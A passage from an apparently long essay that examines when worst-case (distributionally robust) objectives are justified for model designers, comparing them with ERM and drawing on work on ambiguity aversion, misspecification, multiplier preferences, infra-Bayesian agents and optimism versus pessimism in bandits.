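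They claim that their account explains more than a taste for known odds does. It implies that people should be cautious when the other side may be better informed and should relax when both sides are equally ignorant. They cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's suggestion that typical investors do the reverse, being too relaxed in the first case and too cautious in the second. They also cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy. Among subjects who correctly treated a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the other subjects were averse to it. This is good evidence that ambiguity aversion is associated with difficulty handling probabilities, but it does not show that the difficulty originated with dishonest bookmakers.

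Some people still make the Ellsberg choices after ruling out an opponent. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, an online essay, reports that its author makes them without inferring any adversary, and that adding or removing a couple of balls of the known color would make no difference. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could answer that a habit can operate without a conscious belief behind it. But they also adopt Gilboa and Schmeidler's standard of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after the analysis is explained to her. The essay's author has seen the analysis and has no regrets, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein need further arguments, which they look for in choices that unfold over time.

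Whichever side of this dispute is right, a designer who faces no opponent cannot justify her caution with the bank's reason for fearing the thief. She should drop the caution if it is a misplaced habit, but if it is a considered preference, she has to defend it as one.

### A test for designers

A designer can check for an adversary by asking whether her choice of model would change the test distribution, meaning the data the model will receive in use. If a different model would have received the same data, nobody is responding to her choice.

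The hospital is moving its imaging onto the wards for the convenience of patients and staff, and the share of portable scans will be the same under Model 1 as under Model 2. The hospital should therefore estimate that share and minimize its expected loss. If it wants the worst-case objective anyway, it needs a different reason, such as a contract.

The answer could be yes even if no one is hostile. Radiographers might notice that Model 1 struggles with portable scans and send more patients to the fixed machine, which would lower its loss. This kind of feedback, in which a model changes the data it later receives, is called performative prediction. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) also describes research on classifiers that lead people to actually improve instead of gaming the result. So she should also ask whether the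 people who respond gain from the model's errors.

Suppose a bank has two fraud detectors with the same error rates as Models 1 and 2. Detector A misses 10% of fraudulent online purchases and 50% of fraudulent gift-card purchases, and Detector B misses 20% and 30%. Online purchases made up 90% of past fraud, so A looks better on past data. But thieves who discover that half of their gift-card attempts get past A will make more of them. Once gift cards are more than half of all attempts, A misses over 30%, more than B would miss under any mix. The bank can choose B because it expects thieves to shift toward gift cards.

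The bank should still work out how thieves would respond before it adopts a worst-case objective. Suppose thieves keep the full value of an online purchase but can resell gift cards for only 60% of face value. B misses 20% of online fraud and 30% of gift card fraud, so a dollar of attempted fraud earns them 20 cents online and 18 cents in gift cards. They stay online, and the bank loses 20 cents per dollar attempted. A third detector, C, misses 25% of both kinds. The worst-case objective selects C because B could miss as much as 30%, but the bank would lose 25 cents per dollar with C. C is the better choice only if thieves can resell the cards for more than two thirds of face value.

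## Ask whether the worst case is only a hedge against estimation error

A designer with a small sample can have a reason to train against the worst case even if she has no contract to meet, faces no adversary, and expects future data to follow the same distribution as her training data. She wants low expected loss under the one true distribution P, but the model with the lowest average loss on her sample may owe that average partly to luck. If a worst-case objective is less sensitive to such luck, she can use it like any other remedy for overfitting. This defense doesn't require her to dislike unknown odds, but it does imply that the worst-case model will do better on new data, which she can check.

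Suppose ten models each mislabel a quarter of all scans, their errors are unrelated, and she tests them on 100 scans. The error rates she sees will typically differ from 0.25 by about 0.04, but the lowest of the ten will be about 0.18 on average. If she picks that model and expects an error rate of 0.18, she will probably be disappointed. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse, and they call ERM the sample average approximation, or SAA. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) notes that the expected gap between the chosen model's estimated and true loss shrinks as the sample grows, so a hedge against it should matter most when data are scarce.

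She has not made a mistake yet, since all ten models are equally good. But suppose an eleventh model has a true expected loss of 0.22 and a sample average close to that. ERM will usually select one of the other ten, a worse model whose sample average happened to be lower.

### How a small worst case penalizes variance

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that one common worst-case objective corrects for this kind of luck. Let z₁, …, zₙ be a model's losses on the n training examples. The ordinary average gives each loss a weight of 1/n. The ambiguity set contains every other set of weights pᵢ that is close to equal weighting, in the sense that

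½ Σ(npᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ.

Statisticians call this a chi-squared ball, and ρ controls its size. The worst case puts more weight on the examples where the model did badly. To see how much harm this can do, write each weight as 1/n + uᵢ. The uᵢ add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most 2ρ/n². If z̄ is the average loss and s² is the variance of the losses, then

Σpᵢzᵢ = z̄ + Σuᵢ(zᵢ − z̄) ≤ z̄ + √(2ρs²/n).

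The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when each uᵢ is proportional to zᵢ − z̄, which is possible if it requires no negative weights. Duchi and Namkoong prove that for bounded losses this condition holds with high probability once the sample is large enough. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus √(2ρ) standard errors, or √(2ρ · variance/n).

With 100 examples and ρ = 2, the objective adds two standard errors:

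| | Losses on the sample | Average | Variance | Penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 1 on 20 examples, 0 on 80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Steady model | 0.32 on 50 examples, 0.12 on 50 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

ERM selects the uneven model, while DRO selects the steady one. The worst-case distribution for the uneven model raises the weight of each of its 20 errors from 0.010 to 0.014 and lowers the weight of every other example to 0.009.

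If these two models are the only candidates and the designer knows nothing else about them, the uneven model is still a better bet than the steady one DRO chose, because luck is about as likely to have raised its average as to have lowered it. The penalty is more useful when there are many candidates. Among the ten models that mislabel a quarter of scans, the luckiest has an average loss of about 0.18 and a worst-case loss of about 0.26. The eleventh model, if it has the steady model's variance, has a worst-case loss of about 0.24. DRO will therefore usually pick the eleventh, which has a true loss of 0.22 instead of 0.25.

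The penalty shrinks as the sample grows. If the averages and variances in the table stayed the same, DRO with ρ = 2 would switch to the uneven model once the sample passed 900 examples.

In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, the robust models did better than ERM on harder problems, where losses vary more. In classification, they did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their method is less efficient than ERM in some settings, such as classical estimation problems where the statistician's model is correct.

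### What the guarantee is for

The worst-case loss is also a forecast of the chosen model's true expected loss. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with probability at least 1 − C₁e^(−ρ), the true expected loss is at most the worst-case loss plus C₂ρ/n, where the constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the loss and on the set of models.

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, ask what the best forecast of this kind would be. They say a forecast disappoints when a decision's true expected cost exceeds it. The sample average disappoints about half the time, even for a decision fixed in advance, because it is as likely to fall below the true mean as above it, and more data do not help. Van Parys and colleagues therefore require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rT) as the number of samples T grows, whatever the true distribution is. They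 then look for the method that meets this requirement with the lowest forecast on every possible dataset, since absurdly pessimistic methods also meet it.

The answer is a worst-case expected cost. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution P whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies P̂,

Σ P̂(i) log(P̂(i)/P(i)),

is at most r. If the true distribution is in this set, the forecast is at least as high as the true cost. Disappointment therefore requires a sample whose frequencies are more than r away from the truth, and the probability of such a sample falls at about the rate e^(−rT). Now suppose another method gives a lower forecast on some dataset. Some distribution less than r away from that dataset has a true cost above this forecast. It also produces similar datasets often enough that the probability of disappointment falls too slowly. Van Parys and colleagues also prove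 the result for the decision that minimizes the forecast.

The proof assumes independent samples and a finite number of possible outcomes, though the 2021 journal version by Van Parys and colleagues allows continuous outcomes. The result is also about large samples. For a fixed sample size T and d possible outcomes, they bound the probability of disappointment by (T + 1)^d · e^(−rT), which can be very loose. For example, if a model is either right or wrong on each of 100 scans, r has to be about 0.122 to bring the bound down to 5%. A model with 20 errors then gets a forecast error rate of 0.43, while an ordinary 95% upper confidence limit would be about 0.28.

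Asking for this guarantee is itself a choice of goal. Van Parys and colleagues motivate it by saying that underestimating a cost harms a decision maker more than overestimating it. That is often true of budgets, but a designer who wants only low expected loss does not care whether her forecast was accurate. If she also cares about accuracy, she can train by ERM and add a safety margin to the forecast afterwards. She needs worst-case training only if she wants the lowest ceiling she can certify. If we ignore the small correction term, a supplier who has to certify a ceiling of 0.25 can do so with the steady model but not with the uneven one.

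The guarantee also has to hold whatever the true distribution is, so the requirement already contains a worst case over distributions. A designer with a prior might be content to limit the average probability of disappointment under that prior. The theorem shows that worst-case training is the best way to meet a worst-case requirement, but it gives her no reason to adopt that requirement.

### Why large samples favor the plain average

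Lam (2021) points out in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that a reliable upper bound on a model's loss does not make the model better. He compares methods by the excess loss of the model they produce, which is its true expected loss minus that of the best available model. He proves that in a broad class of problems, neither DRO nor regularization can improve on ERM by this measure when the sample is large.

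The reason is easiest to see with a single parameter. ERM misses the best value by about Y/√n, where Y is normally distributed with mean zero. A small ambiguity set adds a systematic shift of a/√n, so DRO misses by about (Y + a)/√n. Near the best value, excess loss grows with the square of this distance, so it is proportional to Y² for ERM and to Y² + 2aY + a² for DRO. The term a² always adds to the loss. For any given size of Y, the term 2aY averages to zero, because Y is as likely to be positive as negative, so it only makes the loss more variable. If Y has a standard deviation of 1 and a is 0.5, DRO's average excess loss is 25% higher than ERM's. If the set shrinks faster than 1/√n, it doesn't change the leading term, and if it shrinks more slowly, the shift eventually outweighs the random error. ERM is therefore at least as good for anyone who dislikes excess loss, including someone who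 especially dislikes large amounts of it.

Lam assumes that the expected loss is smooth in the parameters, the number of parameters stays fixed as the sample grows, and the ambiguity set shrinks to the training sample. Under further regularity conditions, Lam's theorem covers Duchi and Namkoong's chi-squared sets.

A well-tuned penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression) can lower the expected error of a linear model, which seems to contradict Lam. He replies that the improvement is of order 1/n², while ERM's excess loss is of order 1/n. With 100 examples, ignoring constants, the improvement is 0.0001 and the excess loss is 0.01. The penalty also adds variability of order 1/n^1.5, or 0.001, which outweighs the improvement.

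The statistical defense can still hold where the assumptions of Lam's theorem fail. Lam lists as examples small samples, problems with many parameters relative to the data, and losses that are not smooth. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's examples, the robust model's excess loss falls at the rate (log n)/n, while ERM's falls only at 1/√n. Lam's theorem also doesn't cover large neural networks, which can have more parameters than training examples, so the designer has to test whether the hedge helps them.

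### When optimism does better

Small samples are not a general argument for pessimism either. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) studies both worst-case objectives and best-case ones, which choose the decision with the highest expected reward under favorable distributions near the sample. It proves that if the reward is smooth and strictly concave in the decision, then, except in a borderline case, a slight tilt toward one of these objectives gives a higher expected reward on new data than maximizing the sample average does.

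A tilt of size δ moves the decision away from the best one on average, which lowers the expected reward by an amount proportional to δ². It also changes how much the decision varies from sample to sample and how much that variation lowers the reward, and this effect is proportional to δ/n. For a small enough tilt the second effect is larger, and its sign determines whether pessimism or optimism helps. When the reward is quadratic, whichever makes the decision less variable helps. The best tilt is of order 1/n and the gain is of order 1/n², so the result is compatible with Lam's.

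Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a shop that buys a product at 9 and sells it at 10, with no value for unsold stock. Demand is above 250 units nine times in ten, by 10 units on average, and otherwise below it by 60 on average. They simulated 5,000 datasets of 30 observations each. Maximizing the sample average earned 189 on new data and no worst-case setting did better, while the best-case objective earned 193. These levels look slightly high, since the ideal order is 250 units and would earn only about 191 on average. But it makes sense that the best-case objective did better, because maximizing the average over 30 observations often leads to an order well below 250, and the best-case objective raises it.

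But the optimistic shop's rewards also vary more. Gotoh and colleagues see this as a serious drawback, because more variable rewards are more sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. They consider lower sensitivity the main advantage of DRO, so their defense rests on fear of misspecification rather than estimation error. Lam gives variability much less weight. A model's losses average out over many uses, and over 10,000 uses the uneven model's average loss would have a standard deviation of only 0.004.

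A designer who cares only about expected loss therefore has no reason to consider pessimistic objectives and exclude optimistic ones, but it is hard for her to tell which way to tilt the objective. Gotoh and colleagues tried to estimate the best tilt with the bootstrap, which resamples the data to imitate new samples. Their estimates had the right direction in 49% of trials with 15 observations and 88% with 30.

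### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have mixed results. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) tests several stock-ordering methods, averaging 50 trials at each sample size. DRO with a Wasserstein set, which limits how far probability can move from the observed values, earned more than the sample-average method at every sample size. DRO with a cruder set, defined by summary statistics of demand, did best in small samples, but both other methods overtook it as data accumulated. *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (2025) also recommends such sets mainly for small samples.

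*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) concludes that DRO may have a lower out-of-sample cost than the sample average, but that this is not guaranteed and any gain is likely to be small. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) applies the methods to real data on how large a fleet to buy. In three test periods, costs rose with the amount of hedging. The sample average was cheapest, a design that minimized the largest regret cost more, and ordinary DRO cost the most. In another period, the differences were too small to rank the methods. In one breakdown, DRO spent 1.7 times as much on extra vehicles as it saved on shortages.

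Sampling error can make an estimate too high or too low, but a worst-case objective corrects in only one direction. In a stock-ordering example from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), the worst case is low demand, so a larger ambiguity set always means a smaller order. ERM orders 117 units, DRO 112 and a regret-minimizing rule 125. The largest regret over the same set of distributions is 6.0 for ERM, 8.8 for DRO and 3.1 for the regret rule, so DRO is a worse hedge here against misjudging demand than not hedging.

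The penalty also has less to correct when there are few candidate solutions, because a bad one is less likely to look good by luck. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that ERM tends to do well on new data in highly constrained problems, even when the distribution shifts moderately, and proves a guarantee for problems with finitely many possible solutions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives bounds that show a potential advantage for robust methods when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. That result supports using robust methods when a designer expects such a shift, but the statistical defense assumes there is none.

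### Let held-out data decide

A designer who uses this defense has to give up the worst-case objective if it doesn't lower her loss on new data. She can test this by holding out some examples, training on the rest by ERM and by DRO, and comparing the two models' average losses on the held-out examples. Designers often choose the radius of the ambiguity set in the same way, by cross-validation or the bootstrap. The candidate radii should include zero, which gives ERM.

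The comparison can take a lot of data. If the uneven and steady models really have expected losses of 0.20 and 0.22, with unrelated errors, the designer would need about 1,700 held-out examples for that difference to reach two standard errors. With 100 examples she cannot settle the question this way, although the hedge is most likely to help with samples that small. She can look at how the two methods did on similar problems with more data. If those results favor neither method, her defense gives her no reason to prefer DRO. If she chose it anyway to be safe, she would be relying on a preference for caution, which this defense was supposed to do without.

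If the held-out data clearly favor ERM and she keeps the worst-case objective anyway, estimation error was not her only reason. She may want to certify an upper bound on the loss, or she may doubt that future scans will resemble the ones she held out.

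## Ask whether fear of a wrong model is justification enough

A designer who doubts that future scans will resemble the ones she held out may have either of two worries. She may not know which of several distributions is right, because she cannot tell what share of scans will come from the portable machine. Or she may suspect that none of them is right, which is called misspecification, because the hospital might buy a handheld scanner whose images resemble neither machine's. This second suspicion is very probably correct, since every model simplifies. It doesn't follow that she should prepare for the worst way her model could be wrong, even though the suspicion seems to give her a reason for caution that doesn't depend on her preferences.

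### How learning can settle on a bad model

Bayes' rule handles the first worry well. It shifts probability toward the distributions that best predict the data, and if the learner's candidates include the true distribution, its predictions eventually match what it observes. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains that this requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. If the prior doesn't, the learner can become certain of something false.

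Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives a simple example. A coin lands heads 60% of the time. In each round, an agent can bet 1 at even odds on heads or tails, or sit out. She considers two models, in which the chance of heads is 0.9 or 0.4, and at first thinks them equally likely. Her probability of heads is therefore 0.65, so she bets on heads, which is correct. But the 0.4 model is closer to the truth, and after 100 flips with 60 heads she considers it about ten billion times as probable as the other. She now bets on tails, expecting to win 0.2 per round, but loses 0.2 on average. More data only make her more confident. If she had initially given a model with a 0.6 chance of heads even a one-in-a-million probability, it would typically have become more probable than the 0.4 model after about 160 flips.

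Sometimes no model under consideration is even roughly right. In one of Gelb's examples, a coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. A learner who assumes independent flips with an unknown bias will put the chance of heads near two thirds at the end of each run of heads, just before a run of tails twice as long.

Gelb argues that no list of models can be complete, so considering more models can't fully solve the problem. An agent that is part of the world it studies would need an exact model of something that contains the agent. This problem motivates infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment. Its hypotheses are sets of distributions, so a hypothesis can describe the part of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest open. The agent rates each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set, which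 is again the maxmin formula. The formula's guarantee holds only if the truth is in the set.

### The multiplier criterion

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a criterion in 2001 that needs no fixed set. The decision maker starts from a best guess, q. She imagines an opponent who can replace q with any distribution p, but who pays a price that rises with the relative entropy R(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)]. For an act with loss L, the criterion's value is

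max over p of {E_p[L] − θ·R(p‖q)}.

The higher θ is, the more she trusts q. If θ is infinite, she simply uses the expected loss under q.

This maximum has a closed form. Let p* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in q by exp(L/θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. By the definition of relative entropy,

E_p[L] − θ·R(p‖q) = θ·log E_q[exp(L/θ)] − θ·R(p‖p*).

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. The opponent therefore picks p*, and the value is θ·log E_q[exp(L/θ)]. This expression, the criterion's dual, uses only q, so computing it requires no search over other distributions.

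Suppose an act has a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise, and θ is 0.5. The average of exp(L/θ) is 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39, or 1.64, and half its logarithm is about 0.25. The decision maker treats the act like a certain loss of 0.25. The opponent raises the probability of the loss to 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45, and incurs a penalty of 0.20.

| θ | Value | Worst-case probability of the loss |
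|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | above 0.99 |

### Distrust or risk aversion

Ranking acts by θ·log E_q[exp(L/θ)] is the same as ranking them by E_q[exp(L/θ)], because the logarithm preserves order. The second expression is an expected loss under q, with the exponential making large losses count for more. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) concludes that if no act involves a lottery with given odds, nobody can tell this criterion apart from expected utility with more risk aversion. A designer who distrusts q can therefore choose the same model from every list as one who fully trusts q but especially dislikes large losses.

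Neither designer violates the sure-thing principle. Strzalecki proves that only the multiplier criterion and expected utility satisfy the principle within a broad family of cautious criteria, in which the opponent's penalty can be almost any function of p. So robustness of this kind need not involve ambiguity aversion.

It does show ambiguity aversion if the designer trusts some odds more than others. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 in exactly the cases where another has none, and q gives both kinds of case probability one half. With θ at 0.5, each model has a value of 0.72. The designer can also toss a fair coin to choose between them. If she trusts the coin's odds completely, the toss has an expected loss of 0.5 in every case and a value of 0.50, so she strictly prefers it to either model. A designer who is only risk-averse values the toss at 0.72, and so does one who distrusts the coin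 as much as she distrusts q. Strzalecki uses a similar calculation to reproduce Ellsberg's choices with two urns.

Many DRO methods put a hard limit on the distance from q instead of penalizing it. With a limit on relative entropy, this is maxmin expected utility, and the equivalence with risk aversion fails. But you can't detect the difference from a single training run. The worst-case loss within a limit η is the smallest value, over all θ, of θη + θ·log E_q[exp(L/θ)]. A model that minimizes the worst-case loss therefore also minimizes the multiplier criterion for some θ, unless the limit is so loose that only the largest possible loss matters. That θ can change from one set of candidate models to another, so no single attitude to risk explains all of the designer's choices. To defend her objective as risk aversion, she should fix θ rather than η.

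She would also have to defend the risk aversion. If her losses already measure how much each error matters, she has no reason to exponentiate them. She can argue that the loss function understates the harm of large errors, but that is a claim about patients, not models. Or she can say that she distrusts q, but then she must explain why that distrust should always count against an act, when q could just as easily overstate its loss.

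### Misspecification and ambiguity as separate fears

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give each of the designer's two worries its own place in the formula. Their decision maker has a set Q of structured models, such as rival climate models, each with some scientific rationale. She fears that all of them are wrong, so she also considers every other distribution, with a penalty for its distance from the nearest model in Q. These extra distributions form what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a "protective belt". If the penalty is θ times relative entropy, the value of an act is

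max over q in Q of θ·log E_q[exp(L/θ)].

The maximum over Q represents aversion to ambiguity, and θ represents fear of misspecification. When θ is infinite, only the worst case over Q remains, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues classify plain maxmin over Q as neutral toward misspecification. If the hospital trains against mixtures of fixed-machine and portable scans, it protects itself against an unexpected mixture but not against the handheld scanner. If a designer justifies that set by saying that all models are wrong, her reason doesn't fit her objective. The reason fits better when the ambiguity set is a ball around the training sample, since most distributions in the ball are included only because they are close to the sample.

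Even adding the belt may not change which model is chosen. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, E_q[exp(L/θ)] depends only on the error rate under q and rises with it. The model with the lowest worst-case error rate over Q therefore has the lowest value for every θ. If Q contains only the training distribution, ERM would choose the same model. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) similarly prove, in an early version of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, that a decision maker who uses this kind of penalty still bets on whichever event is more likely under every model in Q. The penalty matters when losses differ in size. The uneven model has a lower average loss on the sample than the steady model, 0.20 against 0.22, but at θ = 0.5 its value is 0.41 and the steady model's is 0.23.

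Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe their approach as "purely normative" and defend the criterion with axioms. Their decision maker has two rankings of acts. The first contains only comparisons she can justify to others. In these, one act does at least as well as another under every model in Q, after allowing for that model's possible errors. This ranking leaves many pairs unranked, but the second governs her choices and has to cover every pair. The consistency axiom requires the second ranking to follow the first wherever the first applies. The caution axiom requires her to choose a certain outcome over an uncertain act unless the first ranking favors the act.

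The worst case over Q comes from caution, a rule for what to do when the models disagree. Caution doesn't follow from the fact that all the models are wrong. Someone could accept that fact and still fill the gaps in the first ranking by averaging over the models.

Fear of misspecification itself requires weakening certainty independence, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom that mixing two acts with the same fixed prize never changes their ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that imposing it on the first ranking would make the decision maker neutral toward misspecification. When θ is 0.5, she treats a 10% chance of losing 1 as equivalent to a certain loss of 0.25, so she would accept a certain loss of 0.20 to avoid it. Suppose a fair coin, whose odds she trusts, will decide whether her choice counts. The certain loss becomes 0.10, but the risky act is now equivalent to a loss of only 0.08,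 so she picks the act. A maxmin decision maker would not reverse her choice. In this respect, a designer who fears misspecification has more to defend than one who is only averse to ambiguity.

### Letting the fear depend on the fit

Lanzani's agent is not averse to ambiguity. She evaluates each act with the multiplier criterion for each model, then averages the results using her prior over the models. A designer can therefore fear that all her models are wrong and still handle uncertainty about which model is best as an ordinary Bayesian would.

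The agent's fear also responds to evidence. She measures how much better an almost unrestricted set of distributions explains past observations than her best model does, using the average gap in log-likelihood per observation. In Lanzani's preferred rule, θ is a constant c divided by this gap. In the coin example, the gap settles at about 0.081 per flip, and her choice changes at c = 0.2. If c is 0.1, θ is about 1.2, and she declines the bet on tails because it looks worse to her than not betting. If c is 0.3, θ is about 3.7, and she keeps making the losing bet.

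Lanzani supports this rule by its long-run results. Under certain conditions, including that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, some value of c gives her nearly the payoff she could have guaranteed herself even if her models are wrong, and nearly the best possible payoff if they are right. The ordinary Bayesian in the coin example falls short of the first payoff, and an agent who always chooses by the worst model in Q falls short of the second. Rules that react to poor fit much more or much less strongly than Lanzani's fall short of one of the two in some problems.

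This is the best argument that fear of misspecification can justify caution instrumentally, since someone who only wants good long-run payoffs could accept it. But the right c depends on the problem, and the first requirement, though weak, is itself a worst-case one, like Van Parys and colleagues' limit on disappointment. In the coin example, an agent who noticed that she kept losing could also stop, or add a model. Lanzani connects the rule to Savage's own advice to apply Bayesian reasoning within a simplified "small world" while remembering that the description is incomplete.

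The argument does not support a fixed level of caution. Lanzani proves that an agent whose behavior settles down ends up maximizing expected utility if her models correctly describe the results of her chosen action. If the models are wrong about those results, she settles on maxmin only if she reacts too strongly to poor fit. A designer who relies on this theory should reduce the penalty when her models predict new data well.

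Lanzani also derives the criterion from axioms, including a weakened sure-thing principle and a requirement that the agent worry equally about misspecification whichever model fits best. A designer who adopts the criterion for its axioms rather than its results would have to defend those axioms, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler had to defend theirs.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Most of their tests use bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. They first gave the agent a single prior instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

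In the second test, an unknown process reset each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which had the higher lowest possible average reward. At worst, it fell short of the better arm by 0.3 per step, while an agent that always pulled the first arm could fall short by 0.5. But each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

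The third test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible $1 behind. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when it was below. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so the test was about how an agent should treat a predictor, not caution.

The trap bandit is the most informative test. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of -1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and prepares for the worse case. Greedy agents pull the arm that currently looks best. Thompson-sampling agents draw a hypothesis at random,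 weighted by its current probability, and act as though it were true. Regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls below that of the best policy for someone who knows what the world is like.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
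| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a greedy Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with a correct prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's, because it kept pulling the worse arm. Medians leave out rare disasters, but the infra-Bayesian's average regret is also higher. The regrets imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, which puts average regret in the mostly safe setting at about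 39 for the infra-Bayesian and about 7 for the greedy Bayesian.

The same figures show that even a small probability of risk can make a Bayesian careful. Let r be the agent's probability that the world is risky. Once the agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10r, which is below the other arm's 0.3 when r is above 4%. A Bayesian that started with r at 5% would therefore also have avoided the trap, and would have lost a similar amount of reward in safe worlds.

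By Gelb's definition, even the badly wrong prior was not misspecified, because it gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. Every agent in the test had the true world among its hypotheses. The experiment therefore shows the effect of wrong probabilities, but infra-Bayesianism was meant to handle missing hypotheses. Testing that would require a trap that no hypothesis includes, such as one on the lower-reward arm. The infra-Bayesian agent preferred that arm, so its caution would have led it into the trap.

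A designer who fears a trap like this one can say how likely she thinks it is. If she says 5%, minimizing expected loss will already make her careful. If she refuses to give a number and prepares for the trap anyway, she is treating unknown odds as a reason for caution, and the fact that all models are wrong does not justify that choice.

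## Choose between optimism and pessimism by how the data arrive

In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up more than half of its possible reward by avoiding an arm that might have been a trap. Researchers who study bandits often recommend the opposite, trying the arm whose reward is most uncertain. But many of them recommend caution when the learner has only a fixed set of old data. A designer who follows this advice can attribute her pessimism to how her data arrive rather than to a dislike of unknown odds.

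### Upper and lower confidence bounds

Suppose a learner has tried arm A 400 times and arm B 4 times, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average reward so far is 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, but an average over 4 trials can be far from the arm's true mean. The learner can allow for this by giving each average a margin of error of 1/√n, where n is the number of trials.

| Arm | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
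|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.15 |

A greedy learner takes B because it has the higher average. An optimist compares upper confidence bounds (UCB) and also takes B, whose bound is 1.15 against 0.65 for A. A pessimist compares lower confidence bounds (LCB) and takes A, whose bound is 0.55 against 0.15 for B.

The pessimist follows a worst-case objective. If the ambiguity set contains every combination of true averages within the margins, an arm's lower bound is its lowest expected reward over the set. Choosing the arm with the highest lower bound is therefore maxmin expected utility. The optimist uses the same set but chooses the arm whose highest expected reward is largest.

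*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers the two rules in different chapters. UCB belongs to online learning, where the learner gathers data through her choices, and LCB to offline learning, where she has a fixed dataset.

### When a mistaken estimate corrects itself

Suppose B's true average is 0.40. An online optimist tries B, and if her new trials average 0.40, B's upper bound falls below A's after 20 of them and she goes back to A. She has lost about 4 units of reward. Now suppose B's true average is 0.80. An online pessimist keeps choosing A, so B's lower bound stays at 0.15, and she loses 0.20 per round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds. Acting on an estimate that is too high produces the data that correct it, but an estimate that is too low keeps the learner from collecting those data.

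With a fixed dataset, the learner chooses an arm once and can't switch later. If she picks B and its true average is 0.40, she loses 0.20 every time she uses it. This removes the reason for optimism but doesn't by itself justify pessimism, since B could also be better than it looks.

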